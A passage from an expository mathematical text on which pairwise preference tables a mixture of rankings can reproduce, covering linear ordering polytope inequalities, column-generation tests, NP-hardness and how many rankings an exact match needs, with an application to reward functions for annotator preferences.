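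$$\sum_{i \ne j} c_{ij}\, p_{ij} \;\le\; \max_{r} \sum_{i \text{ above } j \text{ in } r} c_{ij}.$$

The left side is the average score of the rankings in the mixture, so it can't exceed the highest score a single ranking can get. That maximum is 2 for a circle of three, with one point per step, and 7 for a fence of three pairs.

A table that satisfies this condition for every choice of points is reproducible. If a table lies outside the linear ordering polytope, a flat cut can separate the two, and the equation of the cut gives a set of points for which the table scores more than every ranking. There are infinitely many ways to choose the points, but the polytope has finitely many flat sides, so a finite list of inequalities is enough. Finding that list is hard. Even calculating the right-hand side for one choice of points means solving the linear ordering problem, which is computationally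 hard.

We can also read the condition as a game between a critic and a defender of the table. The critic picks a comparison, "i over j", and the defender picks a ranking, neither knowing the other's choice. The critic receives p_ij dollars but pays one dollar if the ranking places i above j. If a mixture reproduces the table, the defender can draw a ranking from that mixture, and the critic then breaks even on average, whichever comparison the critic picks.

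If no mixture reproduces the table, every mixture places some i above some j less often than p_ij. The critic could therefore profit from any mixture he knew in advance. By the minimax theorem from game theory, he can also guarantee an average profit without knowing the mixture, by choosing comparisons at random with suitable probabilities. Those probabilities serve as the points c_ij. Against the six-option table, he can pick each of the nine fence comparisons with probability 1/9. On average, he then receives 83.3 cents and pays at most 77.8.

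In *A game theoretic approach to the binary stochastic choice problem*, Gilboa and Monderer (1992) also used game theory to study which tables are reproducible. They proved an equivalence theorem that they describe as an implicit characterization. It identifies the reproducible tables without listing all the inequalities. The theorem also helped them derive explicit conditions, including a new set that generalizes both Cohen and Falmagne's inequalities and an earlier set found by Fishburn.

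### Möbius ladders

A fence with three pairs contains three circles of four, one for each choice of two pairs. The circles form a ring, since any two of them have one pair i in common and share the step uᵢ over vᵢ. For example, the circle for pairs 1 and 2 shares u₂ over v₂ with the circle for pairs 2 and 3.

A ranking must disagree with at least one step in every circle. Disagreeing with a shared step covers two circles, so a ranking must disagree with at least two steps to cover all three. The average number of disagreements in a mixture of rankings is therefore at least 2. If a table has half the crowd disagreeing with each of the three shared steps and nobody disagreeing with the others, the disagreement in every circle adds up to 1, but the total is only 1.5, so no mixture can reproduce the table.

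The same thing happens with any odd number of circles in a ring. Such rings are Möbius ladders, like the one in Tselentis and Baumeler's game. With k circles, a ranking needs at least (k + 1)/2 disagreements, while a table can satisfy the limit for each circle with only k/2. The inequality for a ladder with M comparisons is therefore

$$\text{sum of the } M \text{ shares} \;\le\; M - \frac{k+1}{2}.$$

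A ring with an even number of circles, k, adds no new constraint, because k/2 is a whole number and a ranking can disagree with every other shared step.

Six options also allow a ladder of five circles, which is not a fence. Its circles, with each option placed over the next and the last over the first, are:

- a, b, c
- b, c, d
- d, b, e
- b, e, f
- e, f, c, a

The shared steps are b over c, d over b, b over e, e over f, and c over a. Together with the six steps that belong to only one circle, they make 11 comparisons, so the limit is 11 − 3 = 8:

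$$p_{bc} + p_{db} + p_{be} + p_{ef} + p_{ca} + p_{ab} + p_{cd} + p_{ed} + p_{fb} + p_{fc} + p_{ae} \le 8.$$

The ranking f, c, a, e, d, b reaches this limit. It disagrees only with b over c, b over e, and e over f.

If the crowd splits evenly on the five shared steps and agrees unanimously with the other six, the score is 8.5. To complete the table, suppose everyone also prefers a and f to d, and the crowd splits evenly on the remaining two comparisons. The unanimous preferences are then transitive, so every triangle inequality holds.

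This table also satisfies every fence inequality. Because it satisfies the triangle inequalities and its shares are all 0, 1/2 or 1, it could violate a fence of three pairs only by repeating the earlier counterexample, in which each of three options unanimously beats at least two others. In this table, only a and f unanimously beat at least two others. So even the triangle and fence inequalities together are not a complete test for six options.

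Grötschel and colleagues proved that ladders built from circles of three or four give facet inequalities if they meet certain conditions on how the circles overlap. They conjectured that one of these conditions, which concerns options shared by circles that aren't neighbours, is unnecessary. Their theorem covers both ladders described here.

### Inequalities from graphs

In a fence, any two of the partner preferences conflict. Other facet inequalities arise when only some pairs of these preferences conflict. A graph describes each such inequality, with a dot for each pair u_i, v_i and a line between dots i and j if the inequality includes both v_i over u_j and v_j over u_i. A ranking that agrees with these two comparisons can't place both u_i above v_i and u_j above v_j.

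If a ranking agrees with all the comparisons represented by lines, the u's that beat their partners must therefore correspond to dots with no lines between them. Let α be the largest possible number of such dots, which mathematicians call the *stability number* of the graph. For each graph, every mixture satisfies

$$\sum_i p_{u_i v_i} - \sum_{\text{lines } ij} \left(p_{u_i v_j} + p_{u_j v_i}\right) \le \alpha.$$

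The inequality also holds for rankings that contradict some of the comparisons the lines represent. If a line joins the dots for u_i and u_j, and a ranking places both above their partners, the ranking must also place u_i above v_j or u_j above v_i, so it loses at least one point for that line.

A fence is the case in which every two dots have a line between them, so α is 1. A pentagon gives a different condition, on ten options. At most two of its five dots can be chosen with no line between them, so α is 2. If the comparisons represented by lines are unanimous and all others split evenly, the triangle inequalities hold, but the five partner shares add up to 2.5, which is more than α. A square gives no such contradiction, because its four partner shares add up to 2, which equals its α.

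Doignon and colleagues describe Koppen's 1995 theorem that a connected graph with at least three dots gives a facet inequality exactly when erasing any one of its lines would increase α. The increase is necessary because erasing a line removes a subtraction from the left side of the inequality. If α stayed the same, the limit would too, so the new inequality would be stronger and would make the old one redundant.

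Mathematicians had been studying these graphs since 1961, when Erdős and Gallai introduced the *defect*, which is the number of dots minus 2α. The defect also shows how far the triangle inequalities can fall short. When every partner comparison splits evenly and the comparisons represented by lines are unanimous, the score is half the number of dots, so it exceeds the limit by half the defect. The pentagon has a defect of 1, and a fence of k pairs has a defect of k − 2. Lovász proved in 1978 that, for each defect of at least 1, all connected graphs of this type with that defect can be built from a finite number of basic graphs by replacing lines with paths of an odd number of lines.

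Facet inequalities can also give some comparisons more points than others. Leung and Lee (1994), in *More facets from fences for linear ordering and acyclic subgraph polytopes*, studied fences that give each partner comparison t points instead of one. If m of the u's beat their partners, the ranking gains tm points but loses at least m(m − 1)/2. The difference is largest when m is t or t + 1, which gives the *reinforced fence inequality*:

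$$t\sum_i p_{u_i v_i} - \sum_{i \ne j} p_{u_i v_j} \le \frac{t(t+1)}{2}.$$

With k pairs, this is a facet inequality for every whole number t from 1 to k − 2, so facets with t above 1 first appear with four pairs. Suppose 62% of people prefer each of four u's to its partner, 85% prefer each v to the u's from other pairs, and people split evenly on every other comparison. The largest total for any circle of three is 0.62 + 0.85 + 0.5 = 1.97, which is below the triangle limit of 2. In the shorter version of the fence inequality, the score is 0.96 for any three of the pairs and 0.68 for all four, both below the limit of 1. But with t = 2, the score is 2 × 4 × 0.62 − 12 × 0.15 = 3.16, which exceeds the limit of 3, so no mixture can reproduce these preferences.

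Reinforced fences are special cases of the *diagonal inequality*, which Itzhak Gilboa had proposed earlier. Gilboa (1990), in *A necessary but insufficient condition for the stochastic binary choice problem*, proved that every reproducible table satisfies the diagonal inequality and that it generalizes Cohen and Falmagne's conditions. The paper also gives a table that no mixture can reproduce, even though it satisfies both the diagonal inequality and the conditions Fishburn had proposed, so neither is sufficient.

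Doignon and colleagues combined the graphs with the unequal points by giving each dot its own whole number of points. The limit is the largest total for any set of dots, after subtracting one point for every line within the set. Giving every dot one point produces Koppen's inequalities, and giving every dot t points in a graph where a line joins every pair of dots produces the reinforced fences.

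They also note that one facet inequality can be turned into another by replacing the points at each dot with the number of lines that meet there minus the original points. A pentagon with one point at each dot stays the same, because two lines meet at each dot. In a graph of four dots with all six lines, three lines meet at each dot, so one point becomes two. This turns the ordinary fence of four pairs into the reinforced fence from the last example.

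Even this family is incomplete. Doignon and colleagues mention Möbius ladders as a source of facet inequalities that don't come from weighted graphs.

### How many inequalities there are

Computers can produce the complete list for small numbers of options. In the table below, the bounds require that no share exceeds 1. This also rules out negative shares, because the two shares for each pair add up to 1.

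| Options | Rankings | Bounds | Triangle inequalities | Other facet inequalities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 24 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 20 |
| 5 | 120 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| 6 | 720 | 30 | 40 | 840 | 910 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 42 | 70 | 87,360 | 87,472 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 56 | 112 | 488,874,988 | 488,875,156 (conjectured) |

For six options, the 840 other inequalities are 120 fences and 720 ladders of five circles. There are 20 ways to choose which three options are the u's and six ways to match them with the other three, which gives the 120 fences. The 720 ladders include the one described above, the version with all its comparisons reversed, and every relabelling of the two. Reinelt confirmed by computer that no other inequalities are needed.

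In 1993, the same program could not handle seven options. Reinelt used symmetry to reduce the work, since the flat sides that meet at one ranking look like those at any other. This left 1,042 calculations of about two days each on a workstation, so a full run on one machine would have taken more than five years.

Reinelt ran six of them, which was enough to find every flat side containing two rankings that differ only in the order of two neighbouring options. The six runs yielded 87,472 inequalities, and Reinelt thought the list was very likely complete. Most of the new types were Möbius ladders, but three belonged to no known family, and two of those three gave some comparisons two points.

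SMAPO's *Linear ordering polytope*, a page in an online collection at Heidelberg University, now lists the count for seven options as complete. For eight options, it lists a conjectured total of 488,875,156 inequalities as of December 2014. An earlier calculation had found 272,160 fewer, so the new figure may not be final. The listed inequalities fall into 12,241 types when those that differ only in the names of the options are counted as one.

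The general problem remains unsolved, but *The stochastic 2-binary choice problem* (2025) offers a solution for mixtures of at most two rankings.

The triangle inequalities are a tiny fraction of the list, but each one matters more than a typical fence or ladder. Half of all rankings lie on the flat side that a triangle inequality describes, because half of them agree with exactly two steps of any circle of three. Only 18 of the 720 rankings of six options lie on the flat side that a given fence describes. Reinelt considers the number of rankings on an inequality's flat side a sign of its importance, and experience with the linear ordering problem supports this.

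Grötschel and colleagues used the triangle inequalities to find the best order for the sectors in economic input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others. Their largest table had 60 sectors. In most cases, maximizing the score subject only to the bounds and the triangle inequalities gave a ranking, so those cases needed no fence or ladder inequalities.

A researcher can't rely on that success when testing whether a mixture can reproduce a pairwise table. Finding the best ranking requires only the inequalities near one corner of the polytope, but a table can violate an inequality anywhere on the surface.

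## How can a given table be tested, and how hard is the test?

A researcher can test a table without knowing the polytope's flat sides by looking for a mixture of rankings that matches it. The unknowns are the weights of the n! rankings, and each pair gives one equation. Finding non-negative weights that satisfy these equations is a *linear program*, which standard software can solve even with very many unknowns.

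The number of rankings quickly becomes too large even for that software. With 13 options, a list of every ranking, using one bit for each pair, would take about 60.7 gigabytes, according to *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*. With 20 options, there are 190 pairs but about 2.4 quintillion rankings. A practical test has to find a mixture that reproduces the table, or prove that none exists, while examining a tiny fraction of the rankings.

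### What a yes and a no prove

Smeulders, Davis-Stober and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Probabilistic Models of Choice using Column Generation*, write the linear program in a form that always has a solution. The task is to choose non-negative weights w_r that add up to at most 1, and to make z ≥ 0 as small as possible, where

$$z + \sum_{r\,:\,i \text{ above } j \text{ in } r} w_r \;\ge\; p_{ij} \qquad \text{for every } i \ne j.$$

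Here z is the most by which the mixture falls below any share in the table. If z is 0, the rankings with i above j have a total weight of at least p_ij, and those with j above i have a total weight of at least p_ji. Since p_ij and p_ji add up to 1 and the weights add up to at most 1, neither total can exceed its share, so the mixture matches the table exactly.

This is the game between the critic and the defender again, and the smallest possible z is the average profit that the critic can guarantee. The critic's side of the game is also a linear program, the *dual*. The critic distributes points y_ij, adding up to at most 1, among the comparisons to maximize the table's score minus the best ranking's score. The two programs have the same optimal value.

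If the smallest z is 0, some mixture of rankings reproduces the table. The weights prove this, because anyone can add up the weights of the rankings that place i above j and compare the total with p_ij. If the smallest z is above 0, no mixture reproduces the table. The critic's points prove this, because they give an inequality that every ranking satisfies and the table violates.

It is harder to check that no mixture of rankings can reproduce a table than to check that one can. We have to confirm that all n! rankings satisfy the inequality that the table violates. This is easy for a triangle or fence inequality, because a short argument covers every ranking at once. For an unfamiliar inequality, we may have to solve a linear ordering problem to check the answer.

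### Column generation

With 20 options, the linear program has 381 constraints, and some optimal solution uses no more rankings than that. *Column generation* is a way to find useful rankings without listing the rest. Gilmore and Gomory introduced it in 1961 to plan how to cut stock material into pieces. The name comes from the layout of a linear program, in which each unknown has its own column of coefficients. To test a pairwise table, the method works as follows:

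1. Start with a short list of rankings.
2. Solve the linear program using only the rankings on the list. If z is 0, the answer is yes.
3. Otherwise, take the points y_ij from the dual. A comparison gets points only if its shortfall is as large as any in the table.
4. Find the ranking, out of all n!, with the highest total of points.
5. If it scores more than every ranking on the list, add it and return to step 2. If it doesn't, the answer is no.

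The last step is valid because the table's score exceeds the best score on the list by exactly z. If no ranking outside the list has a higher score than the best one on it, the table scores higher than every ranking.

We can run the method by hand on a cycle of 70% majorities, with a over b, b over c and c over a. Suppose the list starts with abc alone.

| Rankings on the list | Best weights | Largest shortfall | Where the points go | Highest-scoring ranking |
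|---|---|---|---|---|
| abc | 1 | 70 percentage points | 1 to c over a | bca, with 1 |
| abc, bca | 1/2 each | 30 percentage points | 1 to c over b | cab, with 1 |
| abc, bca, cab | 1/3 each | 3.3 percentage points | 1/3 to each step of the cycle | None scores above 2/3 |

In the first round, everyone prefers a to c, but the table requires 70% to prefer c to a. We can add any of the three rankings that place c above a, and we choose bca. Still nobody prefers c to b, while the table requires 30%, so we add cab. The best mixture of these rankings then falls 3.3 percentage points short on each step of the cycle. The table now scores 0.7, but no ranking scores above 2/3, so no mixture of rankings can reproduce the table. Multiplying the points by three gives the triangle inequality, so we didn't need to know it in advance.

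Jane's table leads to the same three rankings. Her majorities are two-thirds instead of 70%, so the last shortfall is 0 and a mixture of rankings can reproduce her table.

### The hard step

Step 4 is the linear ordering problem, which is *NP-hard*, with the dual's points as the scores. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such algorithms can solve, and NP is the class for which they can check the evidence for a yes. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, so P would equal NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

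Each round needs only a ranking that scores more than the current list, not the best one, and simple heuristics usually find one. Smeulders and colleagues' 2018 version builds a ranking by inserting one option at a time in the best available place, then moves single options up or down until no move raises the score. It uses an exact solver only when this heuristic fails to find a higher-scoring ranking. The method can therefore reach a yes without any exact search, but a no requires at least one, to show that the heuristic hasn't missed a better ranking.

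### How long the tests take

Smeulders and colleagues ran their first trials, all with 20 options, on an ordinary dual-core computer. They tested tables of random shares and tables they had built from random rankings with random weights.

| How they made the table | Tables | Average time | Average rankings generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shares | 10 | 6.2 seconds | 77 |
| Mixture of 5 rankings | 5 | 1,249 seconds | 1,409 |
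| Mixture of 10 rankings | 5 | 63 seconds | 400 |
| Mixture of 20 rankings | 5 | 32 seconds | 248 |

The random tables were all outside the polytope and were easy to reject, because a random table on 20 options violates about 380 of the 2,280 triangle inequalities. Checking those inequalities directly would have rejected them almost immediately, so the 6.2 seconds is weak evidence of how long harder tables would take.

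Tables built from the fewest rankings took the longest to test. Smeulders and colleagues explain that these tables tend to lie near the boundary of the polytope, where only particular sets of rankings can reproduce them. Many more mixtures can reproduce a table closer to the centre.

By a rough calculation, five random rankings all agree on about 12 of the 190 pairs, and their mixture satisfies about 71 triangle inequalities with equality. Any mixture that reproduces the table can contain only rankings that agree with all 12 preferences and satisfy all 71 inequalities with equality. With ten rankings, the expected numbers fall to about 0.4 and 2, and with 20 they are nearly zero. The restrictions on tables made from five rankings are why the program generated 1,409 rankings, on average, to reproduce them.

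In the 2018 trials, Smeulders and colleagues also took random tables on 20 options and changed the shares as little as possible until every triangle inequality held. None of the 20 resulting tables was reproducible, so carefully built counterexamples like the six-option fence are not the only tables that satisfy the triangle inequalities but lie outside the polytope. These tables also took the longest to test on average.

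| Table | Exact search every time | Heuristic search first |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of 20 rankings | 12 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| Mixture of 5 rankings | 1,578 seconds | 61 seconds |
| Random shares | 2 seconds | 0.14 seconds |
| Random shares, adjusted to satisfy the triangle inequalities | Over 3,600 seconds | 1,447 seconds |

A change to the stopping rule cut the last figure from 1,447 seconds to 25. Suppose the rankings on the list score at most 0.5, the best of all rankings scores 0.6, and the table scores 0.7. No mixture can reproduce the table, because it scores more than every ranking. The original rule would still add the best ranking to the list and continue, because that might reduce the shortfall, but a yes-or-no test doesn't need the shortfall's precise value. The new rule stops the search once the table is known to outscore every ranking, which happened at the first call to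 the exact solver on each of these tables. Adding several rankings per round reduced the average further, to 16 seconds.

Statistical work can require thousands of tests on similar tables. Smeulders and colleagues used data from 32 people who each compared eight options, and drew 10,000 plausible tables for each person. Testing one person's tables took 15 minutes on average with exact searches only, and the heuristics cut this to one minute. Saving the violated inequality from each table that failed, and checking new tables against the saved inequalities first, cut the time to about a second. Nearly all of the saved inequalities were triangle inequalities.

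Smeulders, Cherchye and De Rock (2021) adapted column generation to a statistical test that the economists Kitamura and Stoye had developed for choices under different budgets, and proved that this test is NP-hard too. It requires the distance from the data to the nearest point of a polytope, not just whether the data lie in the polytope.

### Working with subsets instead of rankings

A newer version of the method replaces the general-purpose exact solver with a search through subsets of the options. Let B(S) be the highest score that the options in a set S can get from comparisons among themselves. Whichever option j comes last in the best order of S, the others must already be in their own best order, so

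$$B(S) = \max_{j \in S} \Big[ B(S \setminus \{j\}) + \sum_{i \in S \setminus \{j\}} y_{ij} \Big].$$

Working up from the empty set to the full set gives the best ranking. With 20 options, there are about a million subsets to consider instead of 2.4 quintillion rankings. Sets of the same size don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can handle many at once. *Alternative Computational Formulations* reports that each search with 35 options takes about 7 seconds, compared with 2,067 seconds for the integer-programming solver that earlier versions used.

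The paper compares complete runs of column generation on random tables and on tables halfway between those and an even split on every pair. All of these tables lie outside the polytope. Each run computes the distance to the nearest reproducible table, to within a small tolerance.

| Options | Random table, subset search | Random table, best earlier method | Halfway table, subset search | Halfway table, best earlier method |
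|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.3 seconds | 2 minutes | 0.8 seconds | 43 seconds |
| 30 | 15 seconds | 58 minutes | 51 seconds | 1.8 hours |
| 35 | 12 minutes | 55 hours | 2 hours | Over 7 days |

Each entry comes from a single table, and the methods ran on different hardware. Still, the subset search took roughly three to ten times as long on the halfway tables, which are closer to the boundary, as on the random ones. This fits the pattern in the earlier trials. The evenly split table is at the centre, and every method finished it in seconds, even with 35 options. On a desktop computer, memory limits the subset search to about 35 options, because each additional option doubles the number of subsets.

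Subsets of the options also give a complete description of the polytope that is much shorter than the list of its flat sides. Davis-Stober and colleagues represent a ranking as a path that begins at the empty set and adds one option at a time until it reaches the full set. Each ranking's weight in the mixture is the amount of flow along its path. If each path adds options from best to worst, p_ij is the total flow through the steps that add j to a set already containing i. A table is reproducible exactly when some flow of one unit from the empty set to the full set produces all its shares.

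This description needs only one inequality per step, to keep the step's flow from being negative. There are n × 2^(n−1) steps for n options. For eight options that makes 1,024 inequalities, while the polytope itself has hundreds of millions of flat sides. Davis-Stober and colleagues call such a description an *extended formulation*, because it uses extra unknowns that don't appear in the table.

A shorter description doesn't necessarily make the test faster. In the paper that presents the subset search, a commercial solver took 4.5 hours on an 18-option problem when given the flow description directly. The earlier version of column generation took 4.4 seconds, and the subset search took 0.04 seconds.

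### Why no fast method works for every table

Column generation reduces the test to a series of linear ordering problems. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proves that the difficulty is unavoidable in the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find, for every possible set of annotators' shares, a set of reward functions whose weighted votes match those shares exactly on every pair of responses to one prompt. This holds even when the algorithm knows all the shares exactly.

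A matching mixture always exists in this setting, since the annotators' own rankings provide one. It doesn't have to be large, because the number of components needed grows only with the square of the number of responses, but it is hard to find.

The proof starts by supposing that a fast algorithm exists, and uses it to solve a problem already known to be NP-hard.

A fast algorithm for finding a mixture that matches a reproducible table would also give a fast test of whether a table is reproducible. We can run the algorithm on any table for as long as it could need on a reproducible table of that size. The table is reproducible if and only if the algorithm produces a matching mixture in that time.

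**From testing a table to finding the best ranking.** A theorem by Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver turns a fast test of whether a point lies inside a convex solid into a fast way to find a point in it with nearly the best score. Roughly, we can locate the surface in any direction from a point inside by testing points closer and closer to the surface. Doing this in several nearby directions shows how the surface tilts, which gives flat cuts that narrow down where the best point can be.

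The theorem requires the polytope to contain a ball that isn't too small and to fit inside one that isn't too large. Both balls can be centred on the evenly split table. Every ranking is equally far from that table, so a ball whose surface passes through all the rankings contains the polytope.

To construct the inner ball, we start with any two responses a and b. An equal mixture of two rankings can make a over b unanimous and split every other pair evenly. The first ranking places a and b at the top, followed by the remaining responses. The second places the remaining responses at the top, in reverse order, followed by a and b. By combining such mixtures, we can reproduce any table whose departures from 50% add up to at most 50 percentage points. These tables contain an inner ball, and the ratio of the outer ball's radius to the inner ball's is at most the number of pairs. The running time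 depends on this ratio only through its logarithm, so it remains polynomial.

**From the best ranking to minimum feedback arc set.** Minimum feedback arc set starts with items and arrows between some of them, and asks for an order of the items that leaves as few arrows as possible pointing backwards. Richard Karp included it in his 1972 paper on NP-hard problems. An arrow from a to b points backwards in the rankings that place b above a, so the number of backward arrows is a linear score, and its minimum over the polytope occurs at a ranking. That minimum is a whole number, so rounding an approximate value with an error below one half gives the exact answer. The supposed algorithm would therefore solve minimum feedback arc set in polynomial time, which is impossible unless P = NP.

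Researchers had known for some time that the test is hard. Smeulders and colleagues trace its link with the linear ordering polytope to Megiddo (1977), and note that the hardness follows from the general equivalence between optimising over a polytope and testing whether a point lies in it. *Alternative Computational Formulations* also proves the result, for a broader problem that includes choices from larger menus. It reports no known earlier detailed proof, although *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* had already worked through the pairwise case.

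### What hardness means for a complete list of inequalities

The theorem makes a complete and usable list of inequalities very unlikely. If a polynomial-time procedure could find a violated inequality on the list whenever one existed, it would be a fast test, and P would equal NP.

Some polytopes with exponentially many flat sides still have fast tests, because an algorithm can quickly find a violated inequality without checking them one by one. But Smeulders and colleagues note that, for several known families of inequalities for the linear ordering polytope, deciding whether a table violates any member of the family is NP-complete.

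A list of inequalities would have surprising consequences even if we had no fast way to find the right one, as long as we could quickly confirm that it was valid once we saw it. Every "no" answer would then have evidence as easy to check as a mixture is for a "yes". For an NP-complete problem, this would imply that every problem in NP has easily checked evidence for both answers (NP = coNP), which most computer scientists also doubt. The search for a good characterisation that Totschnig and colleagues describe may therefore have lasted 60 years because no such characterisation exists.

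Adding extra unknowns doesn't avoid the problem either. Davis-Stober and colleagues report that every such extended formulation needs at least (3/2)^⌊n/2⌋ inequalities, where ⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down. This bound holds whether or not P equals NP. It is only 58 for 20 options, which is no obstacle, but it exceeds 600 million for 100 options.

Totschnig and colleagues relax the question by letting people leave some options unranked against each other. They measure a person's indecision by the size of the largest group of options in which the person ranks no option above another. If this size can be as high as n, every table has a population that matches it. But finding the lowest limit on indecision that allows a match is NP-complete, even when every share in the table is 0 or 1. Checking whether a mixture of full rankings matches such a table is easy, because everyone would have to hold the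 same ranking.

### What remains practical

NP-hardness describes the worst case as the number of options grows, so small tables can still be tested quickly. For up to seven options, a computer can check the complete list of inequalities in well under a second. For larger tables, column generation has handled difficult cases with 20 options in under half a minute, and the subset search extends the range to about 35 options.

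If a reward function can take any form and annotators compare responses only within prompts, we can test each prompt separately, because the function can rank the responses to one prompt in any order regardless of how it ranks the responses to other prompts. The relevant n is therefore the number of responses to a single prompt. For a dataset with a million prompts and five responses to each, we only need to check 20 triangle inequalities per prompt and that every share lies between 0 and 1. Testing a single prompt with 100 responses could be much harder.

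A fast method may still succeed on most tables. The hardness proof shows that every fast algorithm fails on some tables (if P ≠ NP), but not that researchers are likely to encounter those tables. A sensible test can therefore start with the triangle inequalities, continue with heuristic column generation, and use the exact search only for tables that remain undecided. Some restricted kinds of ranking, such as those in which all preferences fall along a single line, also have a fast exact test.

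The theorem applies only to exact matches. Measured shares contain sampling error, so a researcher who knows each share only to within a few percentage points has little reason to match them exactly. When a table lies very close to the boundary, the slowest part of an exact test may resolve a difference much smaller than the error in the data.

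## How many rankings does an exact match need?

If any mixture of rankings reproduces a table on n options, then some mixture of at most

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2} + 1$$

rankings reproduces it too. The limit is one more than the number of pairs, so it is 4 for three options, 46 for ten and 4,951 for a hundred. Ten options have more than 3.6 million possible rankings, but an exact match never needs more than 46 of them.

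The limit comes from a theorem that Constantin Carathéodory published in 1911. It implies that any point in a flat-sided solid with d dimensions is a weighted average of at most d + 1 of the solid's corners. The linear ordering polytope has one dimension for each pair of options, and its corners are the rankings. *Uncovering latent consensus in heterogeneous populations* uses the theorem to bound the number of hidden groups in a population of voters. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* uses it to bound the number of reward functions needed for an exact match on a single prompt.

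### Removing one ranking at a time

The proof shows how to shorten a mixture that has too many rankings. We look for changes δ_r to the weights that leave the table as it is:

$$\sum_r \delta_r = 0, \qquad \sum_{r\,:\,i \text{ above } j \text{ in } r} \delta_r = 0 \quad \text{for every pair } i, j.$$

This gives one equation for each pair, plus one for the total. If the mixture has more rankings than there are equations, they have a solution in which not all the changes are zero. The changes add up to zero, so some must be negative. We scale the changes up from zero until a weight first reaches zero. That ranking drops out, and every share stays the same. We can repeat this as long as the mixture has more than n(n−1)/2 + 1 rankings.

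For example, the earlier mixture for a cycle of 60% majorities has six rankings. A ranking and its reverse, in equal amounts, split every pair evenly, so we can move weight from one such couple to another without changing the table.

| | abc | cba | cab | bac | bca | acb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mixture | 4/15 | 1/15 | 4/15 | 1/15 | 4/15 | 1/15 |
| After moving 1/15 each from cab and bac | 5/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 | 0 | 4/15 | 1/15 |
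| After moving 1/15 each from bca and acb | 6/15 | 3/15 | 3/15 | 0 | 3/15 | 0 |

The result is 40% abc and 20% each of bca, cab and cba.

Each step needs only ordinary linear algebra, so removing rankings from a mixture is easy even when finding the mixture was hard. With 20 options, we can always reduce a mixture to at most 191 rankings, about half the limit of 381 that follows from the linear program's constraints.

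### Tables that need two, three or four

With three options, an exact match needs at most four rankings, and some tables need fewer. A table can also contain a cycle in which the same share prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a.

If every share is 50%, two rankings are enough, with half the crowd holding abc and the other half cba. One ranking can't do it, because every preference would then be unanimous. A ranking and its reverse reproduce an even split on any number of options, so an evenly split table on a hundred options needs two rankings rather than 4,951.

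If every share is two-thirds, as in Jane's table, three rankings are necessary, because only an equal mixture of abc, bca and cab reproduces the table.

If every share is 60%, the mixture needs four rankings. The shares add up to 1.8, so abc, bca and cab, which agree with two steps each, must have a total weight of 80%, and the rankings that agree with only one step must have the other 20%. If abc, bca or cab were missing, the other two would have the whole 80%, and the step they have in common would get a share of at least 80% instead of 60%. The mixture therefore needs all three, and at least one more ranking for the remaining 20%.

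The same argument works for any share q between 1/2 and 2/3. The rankings abc, bca and cab must have total weight 3q − 1, which is more than q because q is above 1/2. So even a cycle of 50.1% majorities needs four rankings, although an exactly even split needs only two.

Tables whose majority preferences form no cycle can also need four rankings. In an example from *Uncovering latent consensus in heterogeneous populations*, 70% prefer a to b, 80% prefer a to c, and 40% prefer b to c, so the majority order is a, c, b. An exact match still needs at least four rankings, such as 60% acb, 20% bca, 10% bac and 10% abc.

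### Why almost every table needs the maximum

With three options, any two rankings can produce only the tables on the line segment between their corners of the solid, and any three can produce only those on the triangle between their corners. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six rankings, so every table that needs at most three lies on one of 20 triangles. Triangles have no volume, so a table chosen at random from inside the solid has probability zero of lying on one. Almost every table therefore needs four rankings.

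The same count works for n options. A mixture of k given rankings has k − 1 free weights, so its tables fill at most k − 1 dimensions. If k is n(n−1)/2 or less, that is too few dimensions for the tables to have any volume in the polytope. There are finitely many ways to choose the k rankings, so the tables from all these choices together still have no volume. Farias, Jagabathula and Shah (2009) prove a general version of this result that also covers other kinds of choice data in *A Non-parametric Approach to Modeling Choice with Limited Data*.

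The argument would fail if the polytope had fewer dimensions than there are pairs. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* rules this out by constructing n(n−1)/2 + 1 rankings that can't all lie in a space of fewer than n(n−1)/2 dimensions. For four options, one such list is abcd, bacd, bcad, bcda, cbda, cdba, dcba. Each ranking after the first is made by swapping two neighbours in the previous one, which changes the share for a single pair. No pair changes twice, so the six swaps point in six perpendicular directions.

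A table on the surface of the polytope, such as Jane's, needs at most n(n−1)/2 rankings, because each flat side has one dimension fewer than the polytope.

"Almost every" is measured by volume, and real tables can easily be exceptions. For example, if ten people each rank a hundred options, their ten rankings reproduce the resulting table.

The distinction matters for reward functions because one set with fixed weights usually has to cover many prompts. We can test each prompt separately, but we have to count the functions needed for all the prompts together. A million prompts with five responses each give ten million pairs, so almost every combination of exactly known shares would need ten million and one functions. Coarse data can need far fewer. Suppose five annotators judge one pair of responses, A and B, on each prompt, so every share is a multiple of 20%. If the functions can take any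 form, five with equal weights match all million prompts. One function prefers A wherever at least one annotator did, another wherever at least two did, and so on up to five.

### Rankings and voters

The number of people needed to produce a table can exceed the number of different rankings in the mixture. If everyone has one vote, the smallest crowd for the 60% cycle is five people, two of whom hold abc. With two options and a share of 50.1%, two rankings are enough, but the crowd must have at least 1,000 people. If the share is an irrational number, such as 1/√2, two rankings can still match it exactly, but no finite crowd can.

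If all the shares are fractions, some finite crowd always works. The weights that remain after the reduction solve linear equations with whole-number coefficients, so they are fractions too. Any common denominator of the weights can be the size of the crowd. With three options, a crowd the size of the common denominator of the shares is always enough. That gives two people for the even split, three for Jane's table, five for the 60% cycle, and ten for the table with shares of 70%, 80% and 40%.

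### Different populations behind the same table

A mixture on four options has 24 weights, of which 23 are free. The table has only six shares, so if the table lies inside the polytope, we can vary the weights in 17 independent directions without changing any share. With three options there are two such directions, and with five there are 109.

These differences can matter a great deal. Here are two populations that both split evenly on every pair:

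| | Half abc, half cba | Half bac, half cab |
|---|---|---|
| People who rank b first | 0% | 50% |
| People who rank b second | 100% | 0% |
| People who rank b last | 0% | 50% |

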